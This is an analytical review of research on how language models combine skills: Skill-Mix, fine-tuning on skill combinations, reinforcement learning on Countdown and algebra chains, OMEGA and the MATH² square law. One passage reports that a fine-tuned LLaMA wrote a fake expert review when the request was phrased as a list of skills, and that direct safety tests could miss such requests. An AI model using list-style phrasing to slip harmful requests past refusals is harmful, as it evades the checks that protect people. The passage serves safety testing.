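*Skill-Mix* describes its results as in line with Arora and Goyal's theory because larger models tended to combine more skills. The best evidence comes from the three LLaMA-2 models, which shared their training data and methods. The paper defines a model's saturation point as the value of m at which its score drops off, and puts it at 2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3 for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

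Three whole numbers are not enough to confirm that the number of skills doubles with each tenfold scaling. Here only the parameters grew tenfold, so the theory predicts less than a doubling. Assuming 2 trillion training tokens for each model, the 2022 Chinchilla formula gives excess entropies of 0.33, 0.30 and 0.23 nats. The largest model should then combine about 1.4 times as many skills as the smallest, or 2.9 where the smallest combines 2. The observed increase from 2 to 3 fits this prediction well, but after rounding it would fit a factor of 1.2 or 1.8 about equally well. The researchers also set no numerical cutoff for what counts as a drop-off.

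Their statement that larger LLaMA-2 models did better at every m and on every measure is incorrect. The 13-billion-parameter model had a higher full-marks rate than the 70-billion one at m = 3 (0.05 against 0.02) and m = 4 (0.02 against 0.00). With 100 prompts, gaps of two or three successes are well within chance, so the data do not show which model was better. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes or training data of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so the much larger gap between them cannot be used to test the rule.

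The scores also depend heavily on factors outside the theory. Xwin-LM-70B and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat are the same size and share most of their training, since both were built on LLaMA-2, but at m = 3 Xwin-LM-70B scored 0.22 and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored 0.02. That gap is larger than the one between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter chat models at the same m. The researchers suspected that Xwin-LM-70B's developers had fine-tuned it on the output of OpenAI's models, partly because it introduced itself as ChatGPT in one reply. Arora and Goyal's theory has no term for the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

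The final wording of the prompt improved the answers of GPT-4 and Xwin-LM-70B but made the LLaMA-2 models' answers slightly worse when m was above 2, so the researchers used an earlier wording for the LLaMA-2 models.

Arora and Goyal expected models to become competent sooner at combinations of frequent skills, so removing the 17 common skills should make the test harder. It did for the weaker models, and for GPT-4 at m = 5 and m = 6, but at smaller m GPT-4 did slightly better without them. The weaker models' results could also be explained without a theory of scaling, since a common skill is more likely to appear in a text by accident.

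A larger difficulty is that Skill-Mix tests writing, which the theorem does not cover. A Skill-Mix answer must also meet more requirements as m grows, whereas every text in the theory requires k skills. The steep fall in the rate of full marks therefore does not contradict the theory's equal averages for combinations of every size. The test is easier in one respect, because the prompt names and defines the skills, whereas a reader answering a question about a text must work out which skills the text requires.

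The sentence limit addresses one weakness of the theory, which cannot distinguish using skills together from using them one after another. With m skills and only m − 1 sentences, a writer who shows each skill within a single sentence must put at least two of them in the same sentence. But those two skills can still appear in separate parts of a long sentence. In a sample answer about sewing, modelled on GPT-4's output, one sentence compares needles to the keys of an instrument and then, after a semicolon, changes the subject to birdsong as the red herring. The grader gave no point for the third skill, modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q"), because the sentence contained an "if" but never completed the argument.

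### Scores since 2023

There are no known Skill-Mix scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, so the figures above describe the abilities of 2023 models, not the limits of current ones. The reference code for *Skill-Mix* lists only models from 2023. Its developers maintain a leaderboard based on the secret lists of skills and topics, but anyone who wants to add a model must give them access to its weights, which an outsider could not do for a closed model such as GPT-4.

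The researchers expected the original test to become too easy for models and planned for harder versions with larger m, rarer skills or specialised fields such as law and coding. They also hoped that independent groups would run versions with their own secret lists. The researchers estimated that on the order of a thousand random prompts would reveal practically every skill and topic, so the lists would not stay secret for long if the prompts became public.

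Harder versions would also need a grader capable of judging the answers. The obvious choice is the strongest model available, but it would have to grade its own answers. The researchers thought this could work because grading is usually easier than writing, and GPT-4 seemed better at grading answers for a given m than at producing them. They still advised people to check samples of the grades.

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used the test again, with m from 2 to 5, on models they had fine-tuned on examples of combined skills.

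## Does practice on some combinations carry over to held-out skills?

Small language models get much better at combining held-out skills after practising combinations of other skills. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, mainly on short texts that combine literary and rhetorical skills. They tested the models on skills from other categories. When the models had to combine three held-out skills, LLaMA's rate of full marks rose from 0.04 to 0.37 and Mistral's from 0.08 to 0.49. It is less clear what the models had learned, and some later experiments found much weaker carry-over.

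### Dividing the skills

Zhao and colleagues used the 101 skills and 100 topics of Skill-Mix. They divided the skills by category, because a random split could have put closely related skills in both the training and held-out sets. The 53 training skills include metaphor, hyperbole and the red herring. The 48 held-out skills come from logic, theory of mind, pragmatics, common sense and everyday physics. The topics were unrelated enough to split at random.

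GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded them, and the researchers kept only those with full marks, 13,957 in total.

| Skills per text | Skills drawn from | Texts generated | Texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 101 | about 5,000 | 4,077 |
| 2 | 53 training skills | 10,000 | 6,277 |
| 3 | 53 training skills | 10,000 | 3,603 |

The researchers included all 101 skills in the single-skill texts so that the models would learn every skill before the test. The held-out skills therefore occur in the fine-tuning data, but only by themselves. Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks failed at a similar task.

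LLaMA and Mistral had an advantage over those networks because they had already trained on a vast amount of ordinary text. *Skill-Mix* estimates that any three of the less common skills appear together with a given topic hundreds of times in a corpus such as RedPajama. Many of the combinations held out of fine-tuning had therefore probably appeared in the models' earlier training data.

The split also leaves some overlap, because the "accident" fallacy, a training skill, misapplies the statistical syllogism, a held-out skill. Some training texts must therefore have combined the statistical syllogism with other skills under another name.

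### Gains on held-out skills

The table gives full-marks rates on held-out skills and topics, with GPT-4 as grader and no points for skills that the text names.

| Model | Fine-tuning texts | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | none | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA | single skills | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA | up to two skills | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
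| LLaMA | up to three skills | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Mistral | none | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mistral | single skills | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral | up to two skills | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Mistral | up to three skills | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The models also improved at combining more skills than any fine-tuning text contained. After training on texts with at most three skills, LLaMA's rate with four held-out skills rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and Mistral's from 0.01 to 0.26. Training on texts with at most two skills raised the rates for three skills to 0.25 for LLaMA and 0.37 for Mistral.

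All-or-nothing scoring makes these gains look more abrupt than they are. At m = 3, fine-tuning raised the average share of requested skills shown in the best answers from 0.42 to 0.75 for LLaMA and from 0.56 to 0.82 for Mistral. A typical answer went from showing one or two of the three skills to showing two or three.

Both models did better on held-out skills than on the skills they had practised combining. When combining three training skills, the fully fine-tuned LLaMA scored 0.24 and Mistral 0.34. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models were already better at combining logic and theory of mind, or that literary and rhetorical skills are harder to combine. Some held-out skills are also easy to show by accident. The definition of "spatial orientation", for example, covers any words that place people or objects in relation to each other.

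The researchers could not afford to repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. They reported no error bars on the grounds that their scores came from majority votes, but voting reduces only the noise in grading, not the chance variation in prompts or training. The gains at m = 3 are too large to be explained by chance variation in the prompts. The smaller rates are less certain. If each rate came from 100 prompts, as in most of Skill-Mix, LLaMA's 0.09 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.04 to 0.16.

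### Knowing skills and combining them

Fine-tuning could have helped simply by teaching the models what each skill is. To check this, Zhao and colleagues trained a control version of each model on only the 4,077 single-skill texts. LLaMA's rate for one held-out skill rose from 0.46 to 0.87, but its rate for three barely changed, from 0.04 to 0.05. If showing three skills together were no harder than showing each separately, a rate of 0.87 for one would give about 0.66 for three.

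This result is hard to reconcile with the abstract learner of Liao, Chang and Hong, which recognises a skill everywhere once the skill is learned. LLaMA had learned most of the skills but still could not combine them when asked.

Single-skill texts helped Mistral more, raising its rate at m = 3 from 0.08 to 0.20, which is 12 of the 41 percentage points it gained from the full training set. Zhao and colleagues think Mistral was already better at combining skills and mainly needed practice in showing each one clearly. Mistral is also the cleaner comparison, because its control and fully trained versions both scored 0.97 on single skills. LLaMA's score rose from 0.87 in the control version to 0.96 in the fully trained one, so part of its advantage from combined texts may have come from knowing the skills better.

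The control's weakness is that models trained only on single skills never saw a prompt that listed several skills, or a good answer to one. The control therefore distinguishes knowing the skills from producing them together, but it cannot show whether the models trained on combinations learned to combine skills or learned how to respond to a list.

### Fewer texts with more skills

The full training set contained more texts than the set without triples, so its advantage could have come from size alone. To test this, Zhao and colleagues drew a random sample of 8,000 texts from the full set. About 2,000 texts in the sample showed three skills. They compared this sample with the 10,354 texts that showed one or two skills. The table gives LLaMA's full-marks rates on all 101 skills.

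| Fine-tuning texts | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,354 with one or two skills | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 8,000 with one to three skills | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 13,957 with one to three skills | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Training on the smaller set gave better results at every m except m = 2, where it matched the full set. The smaller set also contained slightly fewer examples of skills, about 15,700 against 16,600, counting each skill in each text once. The benefit therefore came from how the skills were grouped. This fits Arora and Goyal's prediction about complex text, although their prediction concerns pretraining.

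The researchers ran this comparison only with LLaMA. On the same 101 skills, adding all 3,603 triples to Mistral's training set raised its rate at m = 4 only from 0.16 to 0.19, so the effect may be weaker in a model that already combines skills well.

*Skill Neologisms* reports a similar effect in an artificial task, in which a model applies operations such as sorting or reversing to a string of digits. The researchers taught a model new operations, always with 100,000 examples, and then tested each new operation paired with one it had not been combined with in training. For an operation that marks even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0, accuracy was 36 per cent after training on single operations, 60 per cent after training on combinations of up to two, and 85 per cent after training on combinations of up to three. For an operation that shifts the digits, accuracy rose from 46 to 72 per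 cent when training included pairs, but adding triples did not raise it further.

### Could GPT-4 have favoured its own style?

GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the tests, so it might have given the fine-tuned models higher scores for imitating it. To check, Zhao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus grade LLaMA's answers on the full list of skills. Claude gave higher scores than GPT-4. At m = 3, LLaMA's score rose from 0.07 to 0.57 when Claude graded it, and from 0.02 to 0.33 when GPT-4 did. Both graders gave full marks on 29 per cent of the prompts, which included nearly all the prompts on which GPT-4 gave full marks.

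This makes favouritism an unlikely explanation for the gain. But the check didn't cover Mistral or look at the held-out skills separately, and two language models can make the same mistakes. The researchers also spot-checked answers and published two as evidence that the model had learned to combine skills rather than to fool the grader.

One of these answers is weaker evidence of carry-over than the paper suggests. The prompt asked for a text about plumbers that used four skills, and it gave the usual definitions and examples. The fine-tuned LLaMA accused someone of lighting a cigar while telling others to stop smoking, quoted "Pride goeth before a fall" and promised a video game as a reward for finishing. All three ideas come from the examples in the prompt. Only the syllogism was about plumbers, and it just went from the premise that no plumber is a mechanic to the conclusion that no mechanic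 is a plumber.

### The novelty mark

Zhao and colleagues applied the novelty estimate from *Skill-Mix* to a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, the size Meta gives for LLaMA-2. By this estimate, a model that earned full marks more than 11 per cent of the time on five uncommon skills must have written some new combinations. To help the models exceed this rate, they added about 1,000 texts with four training skills each. The table gives the rates at m = 5 without common skills.

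| Model | Fine-tuning texts | Training skills | Held-out skills | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | up to three skills | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA | up to four skills | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Mistral | up to three skills | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mistral | up to four skills | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Both models passed the mark on training skills, but neither did on held-out skills. Mistral's earlier rate of 0.13 on five held-out skills does not count because it included common skills. Excluding those skills lowered the rate to 0.03, so many of the successes probably involved skills that appear in ordinary text anyway.

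The estimate assumes the worst case, so failing to pass the mark does not mean that the models copied. Zhao and colleagues expect that more texts with four skills would eventually lift the models above 11 per cent.

The table gives some reason to doubt this for held-out skills. The added texts raised the rates on training skills by 13 and 23 percentage points, but on held-out skills LLaMA gained 3 points and Mistral lost 1. Zhao and colleagues write that the ability to combine held-out skills improved "at the same rate" as for training skills, which fairly describes the results with two or three skills but not the figures above. However, rates this low depend on very few successes.

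### Meta-skill, task format or released ability

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models acquired a "meta-skill", a general ability to combine skills, including ones they have not practised together. Fine-tuning may instead have taught the models what a good Skill-Mix answer looks like, or led them to use an ability they already had.

The models learned to do more than keep to the sentence limit. The researchers also recorded a looser score, under which an answer could lose one of the three points for topic, coherence and length and still count as a success. At m = 3, the original LLaMA scored 0.05 on this measure and 0.04 on the strict one, so its failures were nearly always due to something other than length, usually missing skills.

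A model could also learn to go through the list of skills, adapt the example supplied for each one and join the results. The answer about plumbers looks as if it was written this way. This procedure works with any skill that comes with a definition and an example, so it would carry over to held-out skills even if the model had no deeper ability to combine them. Leaving the examples out of the prompt would be a simple way to test this.

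Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* that practice with the format alone can help models combine skills. They trained models on single literary or rhetorical skills, with written-out reasoning before each answer, and tested them on sentences that needed one skill of each kind. In one version, they put random letters where the reasoning about an earlier skill would go. The letters contained no information about combining skills, but the model learned from them to continue with a second piece of reasoning after a first.

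This raised the average share of requested skills in the answers from 39 to 50 per cent for Llama 2-7B, and from 58 to 67 per cent for Qwen 2.5-7B, although the models had seen no example of two skills together. At test time, Yin and colleagues also prompted the models to reason once for each skill, so part of the gain may depend on that prompting.

Fine-tuning may have released an ability the models already had. Without it, Mistral earned full marks on 48 per cent of prompts with two held-out skills. A few thousand short texts are also very little compared with a pretraining corpus, so they seem more likely to redirect an existing ability than to create one. To test this, researchers could draw hundreds of answers per prompt from the original models instead of three. If correct combinations of three or four skills turned up regularly among them, fine-tuning would mainly have made rare successes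 common.

The fine-tuned LLaMA could also use skills outside the list of 101. Zhao and colleagues defined a new one, "false claim of expertise", and asked for a tweet that combined it with jargon and an appeal to authority. The model wrote a fake review of a grocer by a self-described "seasoned agrologist". The review ended with hashtags naming the skills, which suggests that the model was working through the prompt's list. The original LLaMA did not fulfil the request, but it may have refused rather than lacked the ability. The researchers warn that safety tests which ask for harmful text directly could miss requests phrased as a list of skills.

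### Random pairs of skills as general training data

*Instruct-SkillMix* uses random combinations of skills in ordinary instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. GPT-4-Turbo lists the skills an assistant needs, then draws random pairs from the list and writes a question and a good answer for each pair. After training on only 4,000 of these examples, the base version of LLaMA-3-8B had a win rate of 42.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 22.9 per cent and Claude 3 Opus 40.5.

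Pairing skills contributed little to the gain. In a comparison using Mistral-7B, the researchers generated 1,000 examples from skills they had extracted from Alpaca. Single skills gave a win rate of 27.0 per cent, and pairs gave 27.5. When GPT-4-Turbo listed the skills from scratch, single skills and pairs both gave 38.3. A set of 1,000 of the longest Alpaca examples, with answers rewritten by GPT-4-Turbo, gave only 19.6.

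Listing skills therefore improved the data much more than mixing them did. The researchers point out that any good answer uses many skills besides the ones named, which may be why single-skill examples did almost as well. AlpacaEval does not test held-out combinations, so these results cannot confirm or refute a meta-skill.

The results fit better with the idea that fine-tuning releases an ability the model already has. The researchers assume that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and they use fine-tuning only to teach the model to draw on it. Performance stopped improving at 4,000 examples.

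### Newer tests with held-out skills

None of the newer experiments repeats Zhao and colleagues' split exactly. The closest is in *Skill Neologisms*, which uses the ten published Skill-Mix skills and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers chose two skills the model was bad at, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. For each of these target skills, they wrote 300 training texts that combined it with up to two other skills but never with the other target. Training on one target greatly improved that skill but left the model weak on the other.

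Practice in combining skills did not make up for a skill the model hardly knew. This is consistent with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, who had included single-skill examples of every held-out skill. The result suggests those examples were necessary, even though they were not sufficient for LLaMA.

The researchers then tried soft tokens, learned vectors placed in the prompt like invented words while the model's weights stay fixed. They trained a separate set for each target skill. With both sets in the prompt, the model usually showed both skills, although no training had combined the two. Since its weights had not changed, it must already have been able to combine them.

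The digit task gave less encouraging results for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers used LoRA, a low-compute method that adjusts a model's weights through small added matrices, to teach new operations combined with familiar ones. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the operations used in training. With a held-out operation, LoRA did worse than both soft-token methods, even though the model had learned that operation earlier.

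*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) also casts doubt on the soft tokens. It repeats the digit experiment with more operations and scores each order of a pair separately. Under the original protocol, accuracy was 44 to 90 per cent in one order but about 13 per cent in the other. In the wider tests, models averaged at most 7.6 per cent when they had to apply two separately learned skills in a single call, but 88 to 100 per cent in two successive calls.

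Practice in combining skills helped only with the partners used in training. When the researchers trained new skills alongside other learned skills, median accuracy reached 98 and 95 per cent on two Qwen models, but it was zero with held-out operations. Even replacing a practised partner with another learned version of the same operation cut accuracy to 13 and 0.5 per cent. In another experiment, training that repaired failed combinations gave 90 per cent accuracy on the practised combinations and 10 per cent when the first operation was held out.

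These conditions make carry-over difficult. Twenty soft tokens per skill provide little capacity for learning a general ability to combine skills, and the tasks require an exact string of digits, whereas a story can show a metaphor in many ways. But *When Skills Fail to Compose* controlled which combinations the model practised, which Zhao and colleagues could not do for pretraining. Its results therefore weaken the case for a meta-skill that develops from practice alone, and make it more likely that the earlier gains depended on combinations in the pretraining data.

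Research on instruction following examines a narrower version of the meta-skill. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports that training on a larger and more varied set of constraints helps models meet constraints they have not practised. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), researchers trained on single requests with a median of 19 criteria each, and scores for retaining instructions over a long conversation rose from 23.6 to 45.7 per cent, even though the training data contained no conversations. The researchers suggest that both tasks require a model to keep track of many requirements without dropping any. The same ability would help on Skill-Mix, where small models typically left out one or two of the skills.

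### What a theory would have to add

Zhao and colleagues state that two of their findings fall outside Arora and Goyal's theory: models improved on held-out skills and on combinations of more skills than any training text showed. Neither finding contradicts the theory, which makes no prediction about text from a different distribution and defines competence only for combinations of up to k skills.

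To cover held-out skills, a theory would need a quantity that improves for all skills when a model practices some of them. The simplest version would multiply the two single-skill rates by a shared factor for combining to get the chance of showing both skills, but a single factor does not fit the results. After full fine-tuning, Mistral's single-skill rates were 0.92 on training skills and 0.97 on held-out ones, and its rates for pairs were 0.66 and 0.86. The factor would therefore have to be 0.78 for training skills and 0.91 for held-out ones. This calculation is crude because each rate counts the best of three answers, but it suggests that a theory must also allow some skills to be harder to combine than others.

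To cover larger combinations, a theory would need a rule for how difficulty grows with m, the number of skills combined, so that training on two and three skills implied something about four and five. It would also have to distinguish what a model can do from what it does when asked. In Arora and Goyal's account, competence improves as excess entropy falls, and a large fall requires far more parameters and data, but fine-tuning raised LLaMA's success rate at combining three held-out skills ninefold without adding parameters.

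## Do the findings hold in mathematics, images and reinforcement learning?

Outside short prose, models also do worse when a task needs more skills. The size of the drop depends on how the skills fit together and on whether the model was trained to combine any of them. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and string puzzles, which have definite answers, so grading doesn't require judgments such as whether a sentence contains a metaphor.

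### Skills side by side and skills in sequence

A short text can contain an unrelated metaphor and syllogism, so the syllogism can be valid even if the metaphor is poor. In other tasks, a model must apply one skill to the result of another. Liu and colleagues asked models to translate "hola" into English and spell the result backwards. A model that gets the translation wrong can't arrive at "olleh", however well it reverses words.

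Arora and Goyal's skill graph represents both cases the same way, because its edges record which skills a text needs but not their order or which skill uses another's result. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) show that this omission matters. They studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must write an expression that uses each of a few given numbers once and equals a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

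Two patterns for four numbers show what the graph leaves out:

A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) and (A ÷ B − C) ÷ D

Both use two divisions and one subtraction, so they would have the same edges in a skill graph. But A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) requires the model to write a division sign before the expression it is dividing by. To make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, for example, it must write 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), where the part in brackets equals one third.

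Park and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, on such puzzles. For four-number expressions whose final operation is a division, the table gives the share of answers of each shape that were correct.

| Shape of the expression | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers ÷ one number | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Two numbers ÷ two numbers | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
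| One number ÷ three numbers | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Expressions with two equal halves were the easiest at every size. Park and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to a "lookahead bottleneck", the need to commit to an operation before working out the complicated part that follows it. The gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks as models grow, from 16 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest, although they call the bottleneck a fundamental barrier. When the final operation was a subtraction, the largest model did slightly better with the complicated part last, at 0.86 against 0.84.

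### Does reinforcement learning teach models to combine skills?

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on examples of combined skills. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries to solve problems without being shown how to combine skills, and training makes the answers that earn a reward more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities or only makes rare successes more common.

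Park and colleagues trained their models in this way on puzzles with three and four numbers. They then tested longer puzzles separately from new arrangements of operations at a familiar length, two kinds of novelty that earlier studies had often mixed up. The table shows how often at least one of 32 answers was correct.

| Numbers in the puzzle | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
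| 3 (in training) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 (in training) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Scoring a model by the best of its 32 answers is generous. The smallest model soon produced most five-number patterns at least once but took much longer to use them reliably.

To test new arrangements, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern built on it. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns, starting with the three-number one. Before reinforcement learning, it could already write such expressions, but it almost never did so for puzzles that those patterns solve. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have taught the model when to use patterns it could already write, which goes beyond repeating the training puzzles but falls short of inventing a new procedure.

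In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning gives language models genuinely new skills by composing existing ones. They tested this with problems in which a model must predict how a series of transformations changes a string of characters.

*Select and Improve* (2026) describes one of its results as in tension with that conclusion. The experiments used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems improved performance substantially if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains. Without those, it did not improve performance, even though the models could solve the individual problems.

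A possible reason is that reinforcement learning gives a model little to learn from when nearly all its attempts go unrewarded. A model that performs each of four steps correctly 40 per cent of the time, independently, completes the whole chain only 2.6 per cent of the time. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models trained directly by reinforcement learning on chains of four string transformations stayed below 3 per cent accuracy. Brief fine-tuning on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 per cent, with half the training budget of the direct runs. This could reconcile the conflicting results, since a model that already completes some chains does not need the fine-tuning first.

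Once a model has some success with short chains, practice on them carries over to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that a model needs the answer to one to solve the next. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 40 per cent accuracy on chains of three after reinforcement learning on the original single problems, and 69 per cent after training on joined pairs. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 58 and 78 per cent. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that practice with up to three skills helped models combine four.

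*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them. It recommends using multi-step problems whose answers a program can check.

### Skills learned apart

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test of held-out combinations in mathematics. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 problems, each of which needed only one of two skills, then tested it on problems that needed both. They did this for seven pairs of skills.

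In one of their examples, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4

The polynomials factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Someone who can factor polynomials and understands common divisors has the skills needed to solve this.

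Training greatly improved the model's separate skills, but for almost every pair of skills, the model learned both and still failed when a problem required them together.

Sun and colleagues avoided test problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. To solve the polynomial problem, a model must also realise that factors of polynomials play the same role as factors of whole numbers, which neither kind of training problem teaches. *OMEGA* therefore tests whether a model can discover a connection as well as combine skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies a related difficulty in recognising that a task is a combination and matching each skill to the right step. Skill-Mix removes much of this difficulty by naming the required skills in the prompt.

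### The square law in mathematics

Shah and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, found a simple relation between success on ordinary questions and success on questions that need two skills. They had a language model identify 114 skills in MATH, a widely used collection of problems in seven areas. They then drew random pairs of skills from different areas and had language models write a question for each pair. Graduate students checked the results and edited 130 of the 210 questions in the final set, MATH².

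One model-written question, which combines divisibility with digit sums, is to find the smallest positive integer n for which n³ − n is divisible by both 9 and 10 and the digits of n add up to a prime number. The expression n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive integers. Exactly one of them is a multiple of 3, so that one must be a multiple of 9, and n must leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. At least one of the three is always even, so divisibility by 10 only requires that one of them be a multiple of 5.

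A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder on division by 9. The digit sum must therefore be a prime that leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8, and the smallest such prime is 17. The smallest number whose digits add up to 17 is 89. It also meets the other condition, because the three consecutive integers 88, 89 and 90 include 90, so the answer is 89. The solution uses the divisibility result to narrow down the digit sums.

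For most models, the success rate on MATH² was close to the square of the success rate on MATH. The table shows both rates, in per cent, for seven of the 25 models tested.

| Model | MATH | Square of MATH rate | MATH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 41.6 | 17.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 62.1 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9 | 48.8 | 42.4 |
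| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.7 | 52.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 60.1 | 60.3 |
| o1-preview | 85.5 | 73.1 | 76.2 |

Shah and colleagues offer an informal explanation. If a model applies skill i correctly with probability s_i and skill j with probability s_j, it solves a question that needs both with probability s_i × s_j. When skills are paired at random, the average of these products is the square of the average single-skill rate. They take the match as a sign that MATH² questions require two distinct skills.

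On this explanation, failures on the two skills are independent, and combining the skills adds no extra difficulty. That differs from Zhao and colleagues' result for LLaMA, which could rarely combine three held-out skills even after it had learned most of them individually.

The square relationship could also arise if the new questions needed more than two skills, which weakens the evidence for exactly two. Suppose an ordinary MATH question takes three steps, each with success rate p. The MATH rate is then p³, and its square is p⁶, the rate for a question with six steps. The law would then mean that the new questions demand about twice as much as the old ones, whatever the number of skills. The annotators also favoured questions that models had answered incorrectly and made some of them harder, which could have changed the exponent. With 210 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50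 per cent by about 7 points, enough to explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortfall.

It does not fully explain the 10.5-point surplus of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This model and o1-preview are reasoning models. Three of the five reasoning models tested did clearly better than the square predicts, which Shah and colleagues attribute to their reinforcement learning. The formula assumes that a model gets one chance at each step, so it does not fit a model that notices a failed step and tries again.

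A MATH² question needs more skills than a MATH question, so in the theory's terms k itself is larger. The law therefore does not contradict the theory's equal averages for combinations of every size.

Shah and colleagues tested only pairs of skills, but they suggest that success on questions with more skills might follow higher powers in the same way. If the law did extend to m skills, it would also produce something like the doubling rule, but through the arithmetic of repeated trials alone rather than a random graph.

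### Errors in long problems

Long problems become very hard when success rates multiply. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 36 per cent of the time. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, is an early study of the limits of transformers on compositional tasks. Later researchers often cite it with *Skill-Mix* as evidence that models struggle to coordinate several skills.

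Dziri also worked on *OMEGA*, which tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, four leading reasoning models of early 2025. All four had near-perfect accuracy on the easiest problems, but it fell towards zero as the problems became more complex, even though they were still short enough for the models to write out a full solution. Extra attempts helped at moderate complexity, but in a task about distributing letters among containers, even dozens of attempts produced no correct answer at the highest level of complexity.

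Sun and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the growing number of steps, but they also found failures that compounding errors across steps do not explain. In about 38 per cent of wrong answers to the easiest problems, the model had reached the right answer and then changed it. On a linear algebra task, DeepSeek-R1 spent about 65 per cent of its reasoning on calculation at the lowest level of difficulty and less than 40 per cent at the seventh, where it guessed more. The calculations it did carry out became more accurate, so it failed partly because it calculated less.

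These results do not describe current models. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results. Its test, SkillBench, uses professional tasks that need two to seven skills, such as mathematical optimisation, programming and data handling, and scores the answers out of ten.

| Model | 2 skills | 4 skills | 6 skills | 7 skills |
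|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.69 | 8.84 | 8.66 | 8.17 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 8.42 | 8.08 | 8.19 | 8.00 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.87 | 7.89 | 7.59 | 6.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.24 | 4.81 | 5.24 | 4.97 |

Wei and colleagues report that every model declined steadily beyond four skills, but their figures contradict this. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with six skills than with four, and GPT-5.2's score fell by only half a point from two skills to seven. The newer models are clearly better, but SkillBench can't show whether they have overcome the accumulation of errors. It gives partial credit, so an answer that omits one skill out of seven loses a point or two, whereas Skill-Mix would count it as a failure. SkillBench also used GPT-4.1 both to write the tasks and to grade the answers.

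### Do combinations appear later in pretraining?

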